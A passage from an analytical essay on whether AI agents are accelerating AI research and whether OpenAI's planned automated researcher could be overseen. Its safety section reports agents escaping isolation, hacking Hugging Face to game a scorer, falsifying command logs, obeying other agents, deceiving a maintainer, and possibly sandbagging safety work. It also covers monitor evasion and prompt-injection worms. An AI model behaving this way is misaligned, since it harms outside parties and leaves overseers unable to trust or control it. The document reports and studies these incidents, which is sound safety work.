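Agents could do most of the research work without speeding up progress if they mainly took over tasks that weren't delaying it. Progress could also double in speed and then stay at that pace. So evidence that agents are doing a lot of the work is only weak evidence that AI is improving faster, and hardly any evidence of an explosion.

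OpenAI's September figures mostly measured how active the agents were. The company wrote that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the activity figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 made a much stronger claim in its headline *RSI真的来了*, which means "RSI is really here" (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

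Pachocki went further the same day, saying he strongly expected, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the company could sustain its pace of progress into recursive self-improvement (RSI). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean RSI within a few years. Outsiders can't check those results. Even if Pachocki is right that the present pace will last until AI systems can do the research, his forecast doesn't cover how fast they would improve after that.

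### What Anthropic reported in June

Anthropic made a much more detailed case in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. It reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

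Thomas Kwa of METR, speaking for himself rather than METR, pointed out that faster coding can only raise output so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each useful piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and discussion, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. Kwa reasoned that an eightfold rise means at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Claude may also have sped up the planning, or much of the new code may need little planning and may matter less.

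Some of it was certainly work that people had been putting off. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would otherwise have spent four years on them, so they didn't bring Anthropic's next model forward by four years.

Two of Anthropic's tests are closer to research. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautioned that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs speed up far less.

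The other test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend is encouraging for OpenAI's plan, but models that can often improve on a researcher's mistake are still some way from being able to direct a project.

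Anthropic argued that this might not matter much, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel (2026), a podcaster, extends the argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and thinks that models' success in mathematics should carry over especially well to AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can test by experiment.

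The argument depends on agents that keep looking. Patel credits them with "incredible persistence", but the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good ideas too soon.

### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best public evidence that progress has sped up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, with about two and a half people working full time. They looked at Anthropic's scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

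The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the benchmarks have clear answers. Progress on open-ended work may therefore not have sped up as much.

METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved this simply by increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Salvaggio was suspicious of the timing, just before Anthropic's stock market launch, and described the report as "commissioned". According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

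The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Under Anthropic's policy, progress reaches the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early-warning threshold in July.

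So AI has probably made progress faster at one of OpenAI's main rivals, at least on well-defined tasks.

### Why ten times faster isn't ten times faster

People who doubt that research will speed up much usually point to the work that agents can't do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents do 70 days of that work ten times faster, in 7 days. People still need 30 days for the rest, so the project takes 37 days, which is about 2.7 times faster. Even if the agents were instant, the project would take 30 days, which is only about 3.3 times faster.

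Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents do a share $a$ of the work and do it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

| Share of the work that agents do | Overall speed-up if agents are ten times faster | Overall speed-up if agents are instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Most importantly, the example leaves out that the automated share can grow. Raising it from 70% to 90% helps more than making the agents instant, and the last few percentage points add the most speed. With instant agents, going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed-up from 50 to 100 times. The argument for a firm limit therefore depends on some part of research staying with people permanently, not just today.

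The example also assumes that people's share of the work still takes 30 days. It could take less time, because agents can help with work that people lead. If that help halved the 30 days, the project would take 22 days and go 4.5 times faster. But somebody also has to check what the agents produce, and ten extra days of checking would reduce the speed-up from 2.7 to 2.1. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

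Anthropic's figures don't fit the simplest version of the formula. Even if Claude had instantly finished the 26% of research and development that it led in August, the rest would have limited the speed-up to a factor of about 1.35, well below METR's estimate of 1.9. Either Claude also helps a great deal with the work that people lead, or something besides AI labour explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

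### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is one possible bottleneck. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so having ten times as many ideas doesn't help much if there are only enough processors to test a few.

Computing power and software both make models better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithms have driven most of the recent capability growth. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

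This supports the case for acceleration, because an automated researcher could improve algorithms without waiting for a larger data centre. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company may need an enormous amount of computing to discover how to train its best model, even if the training itself takes less than people assumed.

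Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Training compute also drives progress, so if it keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software progress then has to speed up by

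$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

This figure is 3 if software supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, and computing stays on its earlier trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess was about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

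In the example above, even agents that worked instantly would have to do 90% of the work to produce a tenfold speedup. The agreement with the staff's reports isn't very reassuring, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as Anthropic acknowledged in June.

The required figure would be much lower if Anthropic had also given its researchers more computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to do this, since otherwise they would run out of processors to test their ideas on. He used a model in which

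$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is the computing available for research. To triple software progress with labour alone, a company would need about 7.4 times as much labour. If it also tripled its research computing, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once one counts the extra computing.

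His argument is plausible, but it shows only that Anthropic had an incentive to buy more computing. Whether he is right depends on how fast Anthropic's research computing actually grew. If he is, OpenAI can't count on agents alone to speed up its research and would also need to keep adding processors for them to use.

### Would progress keep accelerating?

An automated researcher that made progress two or three times faster would be a huge success for OpenAI, but it wouldn't necessarily cause an explosion in AI progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this distinction two days after Pachocki's March interview was published, while writing about recursive self-improvement in general. Lambert, Epoch AI's staff and the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, don't seem to have responded to the interview directly.

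In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is transforming research and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he doubts that each improvement will lead to a bigger one. Agents are good at improving a single measure, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also thinks that adding more agents produces more repetition, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

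Lambert expected progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has been faster than linear over the past year. But one doubling doesn't refute him, because progress could have sped up once and then continued at a steady pace.

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, put a number on the doubt. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. To see what this means, suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement $r$ times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

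$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

In this simplified version, Naam's estimate would put $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Self-improvement would then add only 11% to 25% to the original gain before it died out. If $r$ were above 1, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last.

Naam published his estimate in September and argued then that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings six weeks later make that claim look doubtful. They don't establish whether $r$ is above 1, since the loop could be considerably stronger than he thought and still too weak to sustain itself.

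Cotra showed that the result could be very different if the acceleration compounded. Faster researchers would build better models, which would make the researchers faster again, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main difficulty, which is also part of her reasoning, is that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to provide more and more labour just to keep progress at its new speed, and even more to increase it.

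Another possible limit on the speed-up is that some algorithms help much only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. If such methods are common, some apparent software progress depends on training runs getting larger, and would slow down if they stopped growing. Davidson, who expects companies to measure their algorithms every few months, thinks the effect is real but small.

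#### What forecasters expect

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lambert | March 2026 | Rapid progress, but closer to linear than exponential |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | The present pace can continue into RSI |
| Naam | September 2026 | Very fast progress, with no sudden explosion soon |
| Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | On Anthropic's trend, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year |
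| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 |

Todd and Cotra got their dates by extending recent trends, which assumes that nothing will interrupt those trends. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Such a quick change of mind may be a sensible response to the evidence, but it also suggests that none of these dates is very firm.

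Larsen and Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*, also expect an intelligence explosion, and they think even a severe shortage of computing power would delay it only briefly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they estimate that a strict cap on the computing power companies use to improve capabilities would delay it by about a year.

Even if Naam and Lambert are right about the loop, OpenAI could still meet its goal of having an automated researcher in March 2028. That system would make its staff much more productive without causing an intelligence explosion.

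#### Slow institutions

Some critics think other questions matter more than the speed of research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

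This argument is more convincing about hospitals or courts than about OpenAI. An AI company can reorganise itself around a new model within weeks, and its staff are probably the keenest users anywhere. Anthropic accepts the argument for the rest of society, noting that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. It thinks AI development is probably heading towards heavy automation, with people still setting the direction. It expects that even if AI systems took over the work completely, the supply of computing power would largely determine their pace.

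Laboratories do rely on slower institutions for things such as chips and electricity. They may also choose to wait. Kahn reported that Pachocki expects progress to be "increasingly" held back by how confident companies are that they can monitor their models.

### Measurements that would settle more of this

The most useful figure would be the quarterly rate of software progress, with research computing held constant or at least reported separately. The rate would rise and then level off if agents had caused a single jump in speed, but it would keep rising if the gains were compounding, even if research computing grew no faster than before. Without the figures on computing, a rising rate could simply mean that the company had bought more processors.

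The measurements would have to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that this interpretation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Companies could also test each new algorithm at several sizes of training run, as Davidson asked, to show how much of their software progress would remain without larger training runs.

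Both companies have begun to publish some of this. OpenAI's November figures separate research inputs from outputs and include the company's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting the share of research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing. Both chief scientists have also published their companies' trends in pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could make rapid gains there while its loss curve looked ordinary.

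A company could measure how much the agents themselves contribute by restricting a random selection of its projects to last year's agents, giving every project the same computing budget, and recording how long each takes to produce a result that other researchers accept. That time would have to include waiting for processors and for people to check the work. If the newest agents cut coding time by 90% but the projects finished only slightly sooner, bottlenecks outside coding would be limiting the speedup.

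## The safety objection: whether people could still watch the work

An agent that can work for weeks without help can also do damage for weeks before anybody notices. In the March interview, Heaven asked Pachocki what would happen if a system that ran a whole research programme did something bad. Pachocki thought the system could go off the rails, get hacked or misunderstand its instructions. His answer was to have other models read the system's written reasoning, known as chain-of-thought monitoring, and to isolate the system from anything it could harm.

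In July, OpenAI's isolation measures failed during tests that its monitoring didn't cover. Most of the safety researchers quoted on the subject since then were reacting to that incident or discussing AI control in general, rather than responding to the interview.

### How monitoring works

The monitoring model checks an agent's chain of thought and a record of its actions for signs of problems, such as a plan to get around a restriction. It rates how serious each problem seems and alerts people to the worst cases. For example, an agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might write that changing the tests would be easier. A monitor that reads this can check whether the agent changed the tests, while a person who sees only that the tests passed may suspect nothing.

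This works only if training doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning itself. If OpenAI penalized a model whenever it wrote about cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might just stop writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only results. Pachocki wrote in September that this was the main reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. He wanted to avoid any long-term pressure to make the reasoning look presentable.

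Monitoring can reveal that a model is trying to do something it shouldn't, but it doesn't change the model's goals. The monitor also usually reads the model's reasoning after the model has acted. If an agent deletes a dataset, a later alert won't restore it. Pachocki's plan therefore also needed isolation to limit the damage an agent could do before someone stopped it.

### What OpenAI found in its own agents

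OpenAI published figures on this kind of monitoring in March 2026, the month of the interview. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company had monitored the coding agents its staff used for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories, or records of what an agent did on a job. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and some they didn't report.

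That is at most about one alert for every 10,000 trajectories, which is reassuring if the monitor rarely misses anything. But the comparison with employees' reports tests it only on misbehaviour that people noticed. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of real cases and has caught $A$ of them, the number it has missed is

$$\text{missed} = A \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had estimated $d$ on a harder test called *ImpossibleBench*, which altered software tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Automated monitors caught 42% to 65% of the attempts on the more complex tasks, according to Mint Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control*, a digest of AI safety news. At those rates, a monitor that caught 1,000 real cases would have missed about 540 to 1,400 others. *ImpossibleBench* dates from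 October 2025, and OpenAI's monitor may well be better than the ones it tested. Still, agreement with employees' reports can't rule out misses on that scale.

METR's May survey of four companies was less reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. The Decoder reported that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that some had tried to hide what they had done.

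### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI learned early in the summer that long-running agents could misbehave in ways its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole trajectories.

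The most serious incident began during an internal test of how well models could exploit security flaws. The main model involved was an unreleased OpenAI research model. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour with METR.

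The agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked so that they could fool it. Within four hours they had found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would detect this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the effort did not improve their scores. It also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents had no safe way to give up, so they kept looking for other ways to pass.

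#### Why nobody stopped it

The agents escaped isolation by combining several previously unknown security flaws. Monitoring their reasoning could have limited the damage. OpenAI ran its monitors on most of its staff's coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

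That estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky. But the test favoured the monitor, because OpenAI had used the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. The monitor wouldn't have had that advantage in early July.

OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, when an ordinary security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it shouldn't have had, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's finding was. A better monitor wouldn't fix this kind of failure, because somebody still has to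 recognise a warning and pass it on.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, sharply criticized OpenAI, telling Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI thus largely conceded Delangue's point, since it had misjudged which work was risky.

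Greenblatt found that the agents had also learned to tamper with the records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs from such attempts. All the examples the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot, and they mostly seemed meant to fool the scorer, seldom people. Even so, a monitor that relied only on the record of commands could have been misled. The agents were much more candid in their reasoning.

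#### How much the reduced safeguards matter

OpenAI had turned off some protections for the test, so one could argue that the incident reveals little about ordinary use. The company later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher, noted that evaluators had also disabled some external guardrails in other tests that summer. He called controls designed on the assumption that a model may be hostile an important complement to alignment.

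This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from ChatGPT. It is less reassuring about an automated researcher, which would work inside the laboratory, with access to research systems and probably to unreleased OpenAI models. In July, OpenAI's protection was weakest under those conditions.

Other laboratories' models have also misbehaved in tests. Mint Research described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos 5 agent invented people to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. So agents have tried to deceive people, even if OpenAI's agents rarely did so in July.

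Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### The pauses, and where the computing went

OpenAI restricted its own research three times between July and September.

| Start | Reason | What OpenAI restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | Agents had compromised its research systems and Hugging Face's | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
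| 7 August | Early evidence that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities | All work with Astra outside higher-security environments |
| 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet | Training and testing of its most advanced models, until 1 October |

Forlini reported that the July pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. Smaller experiments and product work continued during the pause, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

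OpenAI used the time to widen its monitoring, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look at the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole course of the job. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored work needs.

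An hour is soon enough to interrupt something like the July attack, which took days to develop. OpenAI still depends on isolation to prevent single harmful actions, because an hour is much too late to stop them.

#### What the August restrictions did to research

The restrictions on Astra shifted processors to other models. OpenAI reported that in the week after 7 August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

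The percentages also imply how large the two groups were. If $A$ is the computing that Astra-class models had been using and $B$ is what the others had been using, then

$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad \text{so} \quad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the total, but the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thought researchers had probably found other uses for the processors they could no longer use for Astra, which fits what some researchers said.

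OpenAI wanted to keep its most dangerous model out of weakly protected environments, and moving the processors to less capable models is compatible with that. But because the processors stay in use, restricting one model does little to slow a laboratory's research as a whole. Anyone who wanted a pause so that safety research could catch up would have to ask what the company was doing with its processors during that time.

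### Why Pachocki became less confident

In August, reporters put it to OpenAI that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, as scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere had found. Pachocki replied that the company knew about the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions, according to Forlini. Less than three weeks later, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

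Pachocki gave three reasons, each of which could matter even more for an automated researcher than for a chatbot.

One is that models no longer reason in private for long. They increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions in training, for example to make the messages accurate and useful. The more of a model's thinking appears in text that OpenAI rewards or punishes, the more training pushes the model to make its thinking look good. In a laboratory of many agents, messages between them would be a large part of the work.

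Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own chains of thought and manipulating them. A model that recognizes that monitors use its chain of thought as evidence may be able to control what it writes there. Pachocki didn't claim that OpenAI's models were routinely doing this to deceive their monitors.

Finally, models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Earlier models had to write out their reasoning to solve a hard problem, so a complicated harmful plan would probably have left some evidence in the text. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, a monitor has less to read.

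The warning is unusually credible because it comes from Pachocki, whose plan depends on chain-of-thought monitoring. He had called it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and he believed that testing those methods experimentally was, for now, arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

He was hopeful that OpenAI might find ways to train models that keep their reasoning readable, or combine monitoring of the written reasoning with monitoring of the network's internal activity. The detectors that OpenAI introduced in August are a step in that direction, and they should help when a model writes little down. But internal activity is harder to interpret than a written sentence about cheating, because researchers must first work out which patterns to look for.

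### September and October

The new monitoring soon faced a real test, and part of it went well. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again", 2026) that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers heard about it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

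But the isolation had failed again. The training had failed too, since the model tried this kind of escape even though its reward system already penalised it. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added in its headline that a "kill switch failed". Neither Beijing Business Today nor Reuters mentioned this, and OpenAI told Reuters that it had contained the incident.

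Some reporters connected the pause with a different problem, which was that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing this. The Associated Press mentioned both in its headline for Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's own incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. Condon also reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

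OpenAI was also still finding older problems. It disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Most of the data didn't come from users, but the company found 53 cases of agents posting images that people had uploaded. Bug.hr's *OpenAI zaustavio trening novih modela nakon neočekivanog ponašanja agenata* reproduced the announcement and noted that OpenAI had by then published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models.

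Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI built an offline substitute, with a large store of saved web pages, so that models could practise searching without affecting anything outside it. It also had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. Bug.hr's *OpenAI ograničio pristup internetu tijekom treniranja svojih najnaprednijih AI modela* reported that, in one experiment, the agents exchanged information without a network connection or shared files. OpenAI said it would not give models internet access during training until alignment, monitoring and security had improved enough to justify it.

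This is a stricter version of the isolation Pachocki had proposed in March, and it should make accidents less likely. It is less clear how long an automated researcher could work this way, because it would need recent papers and new software, and it might eventually run experiments in outside laboratories. Each connection would make the system more useful but also give it another possible way out of isolation.

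In a pilot review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but that the groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

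### Off the rails, hacked or confused

Pachocki's worry that a system could act outside its instructions came true more clearly than his other two. In July, hundreds of agents abandoned their tasks for a shared project that nobody had assigned. The escape in September was a smaller case of the same problem.

The evidence on hacking is more indirect, because none of these incidents involved an outsider taking control of OpenAI's agents. But the agents were far too willing to take orders from one another. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. In September, it also published a study of prompt injections, which are pieces of text that trick a model into following someone else's instructions.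 In simulations, some of them spread from one agent to another like a computer worm. OpenAI hadn't seen this affect anything outside its training and testing environments. If an attacker got one such message into a laboratory of thousands of agents, it might spread to the others without any further hacking.

Misunderstood instructions explain very little of what happened in July, since some of the agents recognised that they were doing things they weren't allowed to do. They may explain one of the cases involving government websites, in which agents gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. This went beyond their instructions but did little harm. An automated researcher could misunderstand its task in less visible ways. For example, it might spend a month improving a measure that its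 supervisors had meant only as a rough guide.

All of these agents did fairly narrow tasks. Nobody has yet had to supervise a system that runs a whole research programme, which is what Heaven asked about.

### Could the automated researcher solve the problem?

OpenAI's most ambitious reply is that an automated researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", as the company said in September. If capabilities are going to improve quickly anyway, OpenAI would like safety research to speed up with them.

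Pachocki supported this with two past examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies used to turn raw language models into helpful assistants, advanced both AI and alignment, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because of reasoning models. He expected future progress on alignment to be tied just as closely to progress in AI generally, and doubted that people could soon develop a good theory of generalisation without help from more powerful systems. He also thought the world would need capable, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI.

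Kahn, responding to both of OpenAI's September posts, called the case for racing ahead circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He added that many safety experts fear alignment won't keep up if AI begins to improve itself. OpenAI doesn't really dispute this. It wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Pachocki also wanted companies to slow down when they weren't confident in their safeguards.

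The argument is circular for only some safety work. When OpenAI's agents found flaws in its new training environment that autumn, engineers could confirm and fix each flaw without trusting the agents. An automated researcher could probably do a lot of work like this, and faster than people.

The circle is harder to avoid when judging whether a new model has good values. No simple test can settle that, so people would have to rely partly on the judgement of the system doing the research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had already cheated even on a problem with a clear score. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, summarised by Mint Research, suggests how much a model's behaviour can depend on what it has been told its graders value. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and gave them documents describing what their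 grader valued. A late version broke a promise in 87% of coding trials when the documents described a grader that cared about completing the task, and in 9% when they described one that cared about honesty.

A model like that might do excellent alignment research whenever it expected someone to check the results properly. Safety researchers worry about this kind of model, which behaves well because it expects a reward. This one lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models, so the percentages don't apply to those.

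Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, put the chance that conventional methods of alignment and control will fundamentally fail at 20% to 30%, though he was writing about AI in general rather than OpenAI's plan. Training might produce models that merely seek rewards or play to their evaluators, or people might fall so far behind that they could see the danger but have no usable way to intervene. He also thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle for more capable models but that companies would not carry them out well enough. OpenAI's July incident looks like an example, since the company had a monitor that could probably have caught the agents but wasn't using it.

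The harder case is an agent that does slightly bad safety research on purpose. It could design a monitor with a blind spot, or report that a method works when it doesn't, and either might look like an honest mistake. The agents in July wrote down what they were doing, so the incident offers little evidence about whether OpenAI would catch an agent that didn't.

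## The political objection: who would hold and govern such a system

Even if OpenAI's agents became reliable and the company found a way to monitor them properly, a small number of people would still decide what the agents worked on and who got the results. Pachocki brought this up himself in the March interview. He thought "a couple of people" might be able to do work that used to take a large organisation, and he called this a challenge for governments.

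### The argument about power

Pachocki didn't set out the argument in full, but it needs roughly these premises:

- An automated researcher could do most of the work of a large organisation.
- Very few people would control such a system.
- An organisation's staff limit what its leaders can do, because they can object, leak or resign.
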